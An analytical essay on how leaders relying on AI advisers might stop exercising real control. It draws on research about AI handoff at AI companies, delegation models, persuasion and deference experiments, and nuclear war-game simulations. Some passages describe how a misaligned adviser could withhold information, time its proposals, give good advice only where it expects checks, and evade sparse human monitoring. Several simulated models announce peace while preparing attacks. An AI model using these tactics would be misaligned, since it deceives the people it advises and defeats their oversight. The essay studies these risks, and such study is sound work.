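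That independence shrinks if everyone consults the same model. FedScoop reports that the health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office all use Grok to some degree. If a president asks Grok about a country, and then asks three departments whose staff also ask Grok, he will hear four opinions that seem separate but may all contain the same mistake.

### Which decisions do AI companies keep?

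AI companies have handed far more of their work to AI than governments have, and they publish some figures about it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures for Apollo Research, a group that studies how AI systems might deceive their developers. The paper uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of a company's AI research and development to its own AI agents, and divides it into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions.

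The companies have nearly handed over the first of these. Anthropic's Claude now writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

Decision-making is the part the companies have handed over least. Pistillo and colleagues split it into direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them, and authorisation, which means approving steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if wrong. Expensive training runs and new model releases both need authorisation. By their account, humans still set the higher-level directions, and senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

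The paper's executive summary makes a stronger claim, that important decisions about safety and deployment are increasingly passing to AI agents. It bases this on Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The estimate doesn't support that claim, because it measures how much of the work Claude leads under human supervision, and a system can lead a great deal of work without approving any releases. The more cautious passage in the body fits the evidence better.

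Anthropic's figure also needs some care because the company rated itself, using its own models. The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", AI agents do large pieces of work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. More than 90% of the work is at that level or above, and the 26% is at the higher level where Claude leads. These shares of work don't measure influence, since one choice about what the next model should be for could matter more than thousands of coding tasks.

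In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the company reported that a human's only meaningful role was to set the direction. The agents made real decisions, which goes further than anything Grok did in the Oval Office, but they worked toward an aim a person had chosen.

That line may be less firm than it looks, because agents that choose the experiments affect what researchers learn, and so which questions look promising next. Pistillo and colleagues worry that in the near future, a misaligned agent with authority over research could favour types of AI model that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time. But an agent could start doing this without that authority, because people who rely on bad results to set the direction can be led to the same choices.

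Authorisation has a similar weakness. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity each week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people read no more than about one transcript in a million. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged cases before anybody sees them. Across the industry, AI agents also build some of the tests that new models must pass and help to analyse the results.

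The executive who approves a release can therefore have full formal authority yet depend on AI systems for most of what she knows about it. Her position resembles that of Orvia's president, except that she knows the field and can order a team to look at the raw data. Reading selectively can be reasonable, since tax and food inspectors also check only a small sample. It works if the sample would reveal the problem, which is harder to ensure when the systems choosing the sample resemble the systems under inspection.

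Pistillo and colleagues count handoff as complete only when no human remains in the loop, and they say the companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028. By that measure a front is always an incomplete handoff, because a human still signs off. Their warning about rubber-stamping fits fronts better. They think the volume of AI output will force reviewers either to approve it without scrutiny or to hand the review to more AI agents. They want the US government to set a common standard for reporting all this, partly because each company now chooses what to disclose and in what units. Nobody can use OpenAI's workdays and Anthropic's 26% to tell which company's leaders are more in charge.

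None of this measures ordinary business strategy, such as which markets to enter or which rivals to buy. An AI company's leaders make those decisions too, and these figures don't show how often they ask an AI system first.

### AI systems with titles

A few organisations have publicly given an AI system a role on their board. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. The law did not recognise software as a director, and in practice the firm treated VITAL as an observer whose analysis the human members considered. In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that its system, SKAI, would have a vote.

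VITAL supplied recommendations, Aiden Insight supplies analysis, and SKAI nominally takes part in decisions. Voting may be the least important of these powers. A single vote matters only when the other directors are almost evenly split, but an observer that prepares the figures for the whole board can influence every item on the agenda.

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI an official title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system, Diella, as a minister that would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella began as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. If it actually chose the winners of public contracts, it would be making government decisions, not just advising on them. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for what it does and can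 presumably change how it works.

The best-known example from a political movement is Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, founded in January 2025. It won no seats in that summer's elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament, and Ishimaru stepped down. In September the party announced that its new leader would be an AI. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student in his twenties, had won the contest to succeed Ishimaru. He became the party's legal leader and described himself as the AI's assistant.

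The party said that the AI would not direct members' political activities but would handle matters such as distributing resources among them. That would give the AI a narrow set of decisions to make, but when the party made the announcement, it had not yet worked out how or when the AI would begin. Someone would also have to choose the system, write its instructions and carry out its allocations, and Okumura was the obvious candidate. The party also had no seats, so it had little strategy to hand over.

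Path to Rebirth is almost the reverse of a front, because the AI had the title of leader while a human held the legal office and probably most of the power. Calling an AI the leader gets a small party foreign press coverage that few of its policies would have attracted.

An AI's title is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Of all these systems, the chatbot in the ship affair came closest to deciding what a government did, though it had no title and the officials who acted on its output didn't know it had contributed. Anyone looking for fronts would probably learn more by finding out who writes the reports leaders read than by studying ministries and boards with AI members.

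All of these cases can be explained without an AI system that has aims of its own. The analyst's chatbot made a mistake, Grok gave a conventional answer to a leading question, and Claude mostly did what Anthropic's staff asked. None of them involves two rival governments that both depend on AI advisers. But the cases are a biased sample, because leaks and letters to the president tend to follow embarrassments. If a minister got good advice from a chatbot every day for two years and gradually stopped asking her officials, there would be no incident for a newspaper to report.

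## Why might leaders stop deciding without ever choosing to?

A leader who checks advice only when it seems worth the trouble can lose control of her decisions. As her adviser gets better, fewer checks seem worthwhile, and eventually the adviser settles most questions, though nobody agreed to that. Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate shows how far this can go and why each step looks sensible at the time.

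### How much checking is worthwhile?

As before, E is the chance that the leader finds the best option, e is the chance that her adviser does, and α is their congruence. The adviser settles a share (1 − E)e of decisions.

The leader sets E herself by deciding how much effort to put into finding out. If the right option is worth B, she gets B whenever she finds the answer. When she doesn't, she still gets αeB on average, because the adviser may know the answer and may want the same thing. Finding out for herself therefore gains her only the difference, B(1 − αe). She goes on checking until the cost of a little more effort, g′(E), has risen to that amount:

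g′(E) = B(1 − αe).

A better-informed or more congruent adviser makes the right-hand side smaller, and she checks less.

Suppose that B is 1 and that effort E reduces the leader's payoff by E²/2. The rule then becomes E = 1 − αe. The numbers here are illustrative. Orvia's president begins with human staff who find the answer half the time and share her preference 80% of the time, so e = 0.5 and α = 0.8. She finds the answer herself on 60% of questions. The staff settle 20%, and on the other 20% nobody knows what to do and nothing happens. She then replaces the staff with an AI system that knows the answer 95% of the time and, she believes, shares her preference 95% of the time. It is now worth her effort to find the answer herself on only about 10% of questions, and the system settles about 86%.

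With each brief, she decided that another hour of reading probably wouldn't change her mind, and she ended up handing over 86% of her decisions without ever choosing to.

Most of the shift comes from how much information the system has. If she trusted it no more than her old staff (α = 0.8), it would still settle 72% of questions. If she had kept the staff and trusted them as much as she trusts the AI, the share of questions they settled would have risen only from 20% to 24%. So a leader who considers herself wary of AI could still leave most of her decisions to it.

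Her belief about α may also be wrong. The table shows what happens if the system actually shares her preference only half the time. The last column gives the value of her decisions minus the effort she puts in, where 1 would mean getting the right option every time without any effort.

| Adviser | Questions she answers herself | Questions the adviser settles | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff (e = 0.5, α = 0.8) | 60% | 20% | 0.58 |
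| AI as she believes it to be (e = 0.95, α = 0.95) | 10% | 86% | 0.91 |
| AI with true α = 0.5, which she doesn't know | 10% | 86% | 0.52 |
| AI with true α = 0.5, which she knows | 53% | 45% | 0.61 |

The president expects 0.91 and gets 0.52, which is worse than she did with her human staff. About 43% of her decisions go to options she would have rejected if she had understood them. Yet if she knew that the system was on her side half the time, she would check more than half of the questions and do slightly better than with the staff, because the system knows so much.

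These figures assume, as the model does, that the adviser's options never do harm. If the options she wouldn't have picked did as much harm as good ones bring benefit, and she still looked into only one question in ten, her result would fall to 0.09.

### What the model leaves out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader knows how congruent her subordinate's interests are with her own. That is a fair assumption about an official she has worked with for fifteen years, but a much weaker one about an AI system installed last spring. Aghion and Tirole mention that a boss might also improve congruence through recruitment, training, career prospects and rules. With an AI adviser, the company that built it does most of that work.

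In the basic model, the leader can also find things out for herself, whereas Orvia's president relies on briefs her adviser writes. In an extension, Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would make the boss's inquiries easier. He gains from doing so only if the congruence between them is greater than e, his own chance of knowing the answer. The president's human staff have a congruence of 0.8 and an e of 0.5, so they would help her to check. An AI system with a congruence of 0.5 would not, because its e is close to 1. It nearly always gets its way while she is ignorant, so it has a lot to lose by informing her. This applies only to a system with its own stake in the outcome.

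The basic model also treats all decisions as equally important, which makes it too pessimistic. If one decision were worth ten times as much as the others and were no harder to investigate, the president would, under the same rule, find the answer with a probability of about 0.98, even with the highly trusted AI. She would sign the fishing replies and study the lease of the naval base. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, and they distinguish this from rubber-stamping. But the president has to recognise an important matter before she has investigated it. If a clause is described as routine in the brief, she may never consider what it is worth.

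In the model, human bosses also get some compensation for losing control, because a subordinate who is seldom overruled works harder to find good projects. A firm can even benefit from keeping its bosses a little overloaded. The worked example ignores this effect by holding the subordinate's effort, e, fixed. That is probably about right for AI advisers, since a leader gains nothing by giving up control to a system that analyses every proposal just as thoroughly whether or not anyone overrules it.

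### Less time and more to read

A president has more than one adviser's proposals to read. In another of Aghion and Tirole's extensions, a boss divides her attention among several subordinates. If Orvia's president had five equally demanding areas to cover, with human staff in each, she would find the answer on only 12% of questions and her staff would settle 44%. With the AI system in each area instead, she would find the answer on about 2% and the system would settle 93%. An AI system that drafts quickly may well also give her more proposals to read.

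Sharing the work with colleagues may not help. When several people benefit equally from a decision, each has less reason to check it and hopes that somebody else has. With the human staff's numbers, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of two equal partners knew the answer, compared with 60% for a single boss. Partners with different aims have more reason to check for themselves, but a clever subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

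Leaders also check less when a decision is urgent. Suppose the president can investigate only after a proposal arrives, and her people would need a day on average to find the best option. While she waits, she loses the benefit of the adviser's option, which on average is worth α times as much as the best one. In exchange, she gets a chance of finding something better for the time that remains. If α is 0.8, Aghion and Tirole's rule has her investigate only when the decision will matter for more than about four days. If she believes α is 0.95, it must matter for more than nineteen. Their analysis also suggests that a subordinate with a self-serving project may benefit from submitting it late, when the boss has less time to examine it, so a late proposal deserves extra suspicion.

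By this rule, a fishing treaty meant to last thirty years deserves a thorough investigation, but in a crisis there may be no time for one. The check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship came when aircraft were already in the air. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* makes a similar point about people who supervise autonomous machines. They get bored and lose concentration over long periods, and the system often acts too fast for them to challenge it.

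### Rivals, colleagues and lost skills

Rivals can impose deadlines of their own. If Tessel's prime minister lets his system answer within the hour and Orvia takes a week, Tessel can make offers that expire at midnight, or settle with a third country in the meantime. Both leaders might prefer slower talks that give each time to read, but neither can get them by slowing down alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies and states as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions. They argue that a company that keeps strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and a country that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that gives AI more power.

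Some of the pressure comes from within a faction. The working paper *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) treats strategy as the smallest set of choices that can guide all the others. In its model, managers benefit from making choices that suit the outside world, and benefit further if those choices fit what colleagues are doing. A fisheries official who thinks the AI's plan is wrong for her own department may therefore follow it anyway, because she expects the navy and the trade ministry to follow it. A strategist without formal control usually has trouble because people doubt that anyone will carry out the plan, but Gans finds that formal control adds less as the strategist becomes more credible. An AI adviser with a good record could then steer a ministry without the power to give orders, and the president would see no transfer of authority that she could refuse. Gans calls the paper a thought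 experiment. He assumes that AI will be strongest where there is plenty of data and less credible where decisions depend on judgement, so his model can't show how far officials would go along with it.

People find it harder to take back a job once they have stopped doing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop building skills they expect AI to replace, and the lack of those skills then makes the replacement more necessary. A young diplomat who expects AI to handle fisheries law within five years has little reason to spend three of those years learning it.

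The worked example shows why this could trap a leader. Suppose that some years later Orvia's remaining staff find the answer only a quarter of the time, and the president's own inquiries take her twice as much effort. Going back to human advice would now give her 0.36, down from the original 0.58. Keeping an AI she knows is on her side only half the time would give her 0.54. She would keep it, and she would be right to, even though trusting the same system blindly at the start would have left her worse off than relying on human advice.

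Complexity removes another of the president's defences. When some options would do real harm, a boss who doesn't know which is best can refuse to sign until her subordinate proves that his proposal isn't one of the harmful ones. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify as soon as she sees it. She can treat soft information only as a suggestion. The president can ask for proof that a draft treaty leaves a certain harbour in Orvian hands, and a lawyer can point to the clause. She cannot get the same kind of proof that a forty-part plan for the next decade leaves Orvia stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for people to review properly, and that any review may depend on more AI.

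### Amateurs and experts

The German sociologist Max Weber described much of this problem in the early twentieth century. He observed that a political master faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts, and he thought this was as true of elected presidents as of monarchs. Aghion and Tirole build on his account of officials who own none of the state's property but can still control much of its machinery.

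This history is some comfort, since rulers have depended for centuries on people who knew more than they did, and many rulers still got their way on the things they cared about most. But human officials also have qualities that help the rulers they serve. They disagree with one another, and the admiral will often tell the president what is wrong with the foreign minister's plan. They live in the country and have to put up with the results. Some resign or talk to newspapers. If copies of one AI system replace the admiral's and the foreign minister's staffs, the president still knows less than her advisers but gets less help from rivalry among them.

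Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that a state has less reason to serve its citizens when it needs fewer of them. Elections are one reason states serve their citizens, but states also depend on them for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Rulers who needed an educated workforce built schools, and those who needed a willing army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. A government that lives on oil revenue, for example, has less reason to listen to its people because it doesn't need to tax them.

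AI could weaken it much further if AI systems generated most of the taxable income, ran the police and drafted the laws. Governments would have strong reasons to go along with this, such as lower costs and fear of falling behind other countries. Leaders would also have a more personal reason, because AI systems that remain under control don't take bribes, build independent power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A president might gladly replace a difficult ministry with an AI system that never argues, and later find that only the ministry's former staff could have told her the system was misleading her.

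In the milder version of the outcome, people still vote and politicians still hold office, but what either group wants has little effect on the important decisions. This can happen without any AI system plotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that even making every system faithful to its designers' intentions would not prevent it, because the designers would still face competition and gain from needing fewer people.

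Their argument supports only part of the case about fronts, though. It mainly explains how citizens could lose control of the state, not how a leader could lose control of her adviser. The rulers of oil states often seem to be firmly in charge, and a dictator with an automated army might be too. To become fronts, leaders would also have to stop checking their advisers' recommendations, for the reasons in Aghion and Tirole's model or similar ones.

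### Would institutions notice?

The main counterargument is that people and institutions notice when a technology is getting out of hand, and correct it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this case in detail. It accepts that people will be constantly tempted to let AI complete large tasks from end to end. But this makes the work harder to follow and control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting risks to be a "natural check against ceding too much control", because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it, so individuals, organisations and governments have many chances to intervene, however fast the systems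 improve.

They agree with the gloomier view on one point, that if a human must approve every AI action, the human usually becomes a rubber stamp, or else a less careful competitor wins. They conclude that leaders should use other kinds of control. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, monitors can call in a human when it behaves oddly, and designers can limit its access to what it needs and make its actions reversible. Orvia's president could stop reading all forty replies, have an outside team examine five of them closely, and insist that any concession lapse after a year unless she renews it. She would then spend less time on the talks and probably know more about her adviser.

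Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition necessarily rewards recklessness. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them pay for the harm they caused. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo, known for its caution, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

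A car crash, however, is easy to see and fairly easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went worse, partly because nobody could reliably trace a social harm to a company's algorithm. Strategic advice looks more like social media. If Orvia's economy is weaker in ten years, people could blame the treaty, the president, the weather or the price of gas, and regulators will have no single event to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis of its own, so their optimism doesn't extend to the advice that armed rivals would be most anxious to keep up with.

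Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about forecasting, a president can always find humans good enough to check her adviser. But those humans must also be quick and cheap enough for her to use, and in Aghion and Tirole's model she stops checking because of the effort it takes, even when she could find the answer. The adviser also doesn't need to persuade her to act against her interests, because she approves its proposals in the reasonable belief that they are probably good.

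Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They say that people may well notice, but that the pressures in one part of society spread to the others. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs or human decision-making while companies that profit from AI use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

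Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that correction happens by itself. Their guide calls "AI as normal technology" a prescription as much as a prediction. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they admit that the US government is not very good at the ordinary policymaking their approach needs. Too many people can block a decision, procedures have multiplied, and even measures that most sides support, such as transparency and auditing, had not led to concrete federal action. The essay is mainly about misuse of AI, but the same weak institutions would have to notice that officials had stopped checking their advisers.

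The worked example still gives the optimists some support. A president who investigates one question in ten will check about four of her forty replies. If her adviser's true congruence is only 0.5, she has a better than 90% chance of finding at least one reply she would not have chosen. She would then have good reason to lower her estimate of α and check more. So even a little checking can stop the drift, if the adviser cannot predict which replies she will examine and somebody else helps her judge them. If she always studied the offers about cod, a misaligned adviser that could predict this could give her excellent advice only on those offers.

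## Do people in experiments keep their own judgement when an AI advises them?

In two recent experiments, volunteers who could ask an AI system for help did so about half the time, and they usually accepted what it gave them. In one experiment, they usually accepted it even when it was wrong. In the other, about four in five said they would rather keep the decision than let the AI act for them. These results are compatible because someone can insist on making the final decision and still approve nearly everything the AI suggests.

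### A trading game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played an online bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and knew only what the colours were worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players earned $10 for about an hour, plus a bonus, averaging $4.50, that depended on how much they had gained.

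Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. As an adviser, it recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On any turn, players could choose to act without the AI.

Afterwards the researchers asked which kind of help people would want if they played again. The adviser got 44% of the choices, the delegate 19% and the coach 15%, while 21% wanted no AI. One player who chose the adviser liked that "I still have full control".

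This counts against the idea that people hand over decisions as soon as they can. It would be stronger evidence if they had given up money to keep control, but there is only weak evidence that they did. In an earlier study, groups of people without AI had achieved 54% of the gains possible with perfect trading. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, and access to the adviser by less than one, but the eight-point gain is no longer statistically significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate for a proposal gained slightly more than those who did, perhaps because good bargainers preferred to play alone. Nobody had told the players that the AI traded better than people, so those who kept the decision were not knowingly turning down a better result.

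The players also acted less independently than their answers suggest. When they had a delegate, they let it make almost half of their proposals. When they had an adviser, they asked it for help with 55% of their proposals, and 71% of those who asked submitted its offer unchanged. The AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer, so time pressure may have led some players to skip it or accept its offer without much thought.

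Players relied on the AI much less when replying to somebody else's offer than when writing their own proposals. They used it for fewer than 30% of replies, and less as the game went on. With the coach, they stuck to their first answer 96% of the time. This pattern may be the reverse of what a leader needs to stay in charge, because whoever writes the proposals decides what she can accept or decline.

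People express a similar preference about everyday tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks, from booking travel to managing money. In written comments, many respondents were happy for an AI to do most of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. The president of Orvia has the final say on all forty of her replies. Wanting the final say protects her formal authority, but it doesn't make her read the brief more carefully.

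### How often do people follow wrong advice?

The AI in the trading game gave fairly good advice, so accepting it made sense. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people also accept bad advice, using seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

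Some of the volunteers could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

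People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% of the puzzles it got right and only 32% of those it got wrong. The chatbot also made people more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

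The 80% figure makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. Most people get these puzzles wrong without any help, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Nobody recorded their first answers, so it is impossible to calculate the weight of advice (how far a person moves from a first judgement towards the advice).

The fall in accuracy gives a better idea of the damage. Wrong advice lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points, although people consulted the chatbot on only 53% of those puzzles. If the whole fall came from the puzzles where they consulted it, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations. On their own, people would have been right about 46 times in 100, so wrong advice spoiled more than half of the answers they would otherwise have got right. This estimate is rough, because the people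 who asked for help may have been worse at puzzles than the rest.

They may also have had good reason to trust it. People who have used a modern chatbot know that it can usually solve a short puzzle, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment that tried to rule this out by using a model that usually got the questions wrong. People answered 27% correctly without the model and only 9% with it, and the share willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. But this rules out good reason for trust only if people could tell that the model was bad. If they assumed it was as good as the chatbots they normally used, trusting it could still have seemed sensible.

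Shaw and Nave also tested what makes people more careful. A 30-second limit made everyone worse at the puzzles, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). In another experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Even so, they followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

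Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. In the study that The Next Web describes, payment raised accuracy only from 9% to 16%, which suggests that feedback may matter more, though the two experiments differ in other ways. That would be bad news for Orvia, whose president has far more at stake than 20 cents but has nobody to tell her whether her answers are right.

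Feedback could even make a leader less careful. The chatbot in these experiments was wrong about half the time, so people had many chances to notice its mistakes. If an adviser is wrong once in fifty times, a leader who gets prompt, honest feedback will mostly learn to trust it.

Intelligence doesn't seem to reliably protect people either. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice, but in the second, scores on the test did not predict who followed the chatbot. People who trusted AI more followed it more often in both experiments, including when it was wrong.

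### Can an AI persuade people better than experts can?

The chatbot in the puzzle experiments only had to give a short explanation. An adviser with its own aims might have to argue for them against people who are good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments. In total, they tried to persuade 6,923 people.

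In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders could all win prizes, up to £1,000 for everyone except the random online workers. The debaters also chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

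The table gives the shift each human group achieved, compared with a non-political chat, and how many more points the AI systems achieved. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | A representative British sample | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm, most with thousands of conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
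| Selected online workers | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after eight more hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 workers and debaters did better than the AI systems' average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

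The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People could barely tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

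A two-page brief might therefore reduce an adviser's advantage by limiting how many claims the adviser can make. It would also give the adviser more control over which claims to leave out.

### From strangers to presidents

Shifting a stranger's opinion of a policy by 13 points is far less than steering a government. The volunteers had no staff, nobody in the conversation argued the other side, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. A president usually has settled views on the subjects she cares about, colleagues who want different things, and opponents who will scrutinize her mistakes in public. If an adviser persuades her to give up a harbour, the admiral will probably object.

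The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Because these figures compare the AI with human persuaders, they don't show how hard it is to persuade a well-informed person.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

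This is less reassuring for a leader than for a voter. A voter who hears an argument in March may have forgotten it by the election, but the president of Orvia can read a brief after dinner and sign the reply before bed. An adviser that briefs her every evening can also repeat its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for later research whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

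The volunteers were also talking to strangers who plainly wanted to change their minds. A president asks her adviser for facts and a recommendation, and that adviser may have served her well for years. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the audience knows and trusts. That is encouraging if the president's trusted source is the admiral, but after enough good briefs it may be the AI.

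They also point out that even if everyone could use the same persuasive systems, the companies that build them could gain influence by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. A government's choice of supplier may therefore partly determine which arguments the government makes.

### Does it matter which model a leader asks?

Different models can pursue quite different strategies in the same situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

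On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. They also announced an intention, which didn't have to match their action. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose action had changed. The other side had to decide whether the action was accidental or deliberate.

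Claude won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 33%. Results differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. When these two models played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

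A ministry that tested its adviser only on slow, open-ended problems could misjudge what it would recommend in a crisis. Payne describes one model that seemed passive when it had plenty of time, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at a deadline. If Orvia had tested that model during eleven quiet weeks of fishing talks, its president might have thought she had bought a cautious adviser.

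The models also behaved alike in some ways. They sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Under pressure some models reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. A president who consulted all three to get a range of advice might never have seen a recommendation to back down.

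Earlier experiments had similar results. In a 2024 study cited by Payne, Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the US and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was described. A 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did badly as a result, and Anthropic's was more flexible. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) goes beyond crises to include scenarios about the spread of nuclear weapons and about arms control.

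These results are tentative because they come from only six games between two models, and the next version of either might play differently. Winning the game is also a poor measure of good advice, since a real president might prefer a draw with no nuclear explosions. The models played leaders, not advisers. A model that orders an attack in a game may recommend something milder to a human who asks for options, or list the attack as one option among five.

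A difference in style doesn't show that a model has aims of its own. GPT-5.2 may escalate near a deadline because it read in the scenario that time was running out and had learned from many books in which leaders escalate at such moments. The reason matters little to the country across the strait, though. If Orvia and Tessel mostly follow their advisers, replacing one model with another could change the chance of a war, and an official might make that choice by comparing prices.

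### Leaders with something to lose

That last step assumes that leaders would follow a model's strategic advice about as readily as volunteers follow its answers to puzzles. None of these experiments tested that assumption. The game players and puzzle solvers were mostly online workers or visitors to a university laboratory, who used the AI for about an hour at most and could earn a few dollars. Payne's simulation included nuclear weapons, but no humans took part in it.

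Real leaders might be much harder to influence than participants in experiments. People who reach high office have usually spent decades among advisers who wanted something from them, and many are good at noticing it. They can ask a second person, put off a decision or start a quarrel between two departments to see what they reveal. They may also look harder at advice that could lose them an election, because they have their own position to protect.

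Or political leaders might be easier to influence than the volunteers, because they have far more to decide than a volunteer with seven puzzles, and less time to do it. An AI adviser could also help them keep power by improving their speeches and warning them earlier of a revolt in the party. A leader who owes her last two victories to the AI has a strong reason not to find fault with its advice on foreign policy, whereas no volunteer in these experiments depended on the AI for power.

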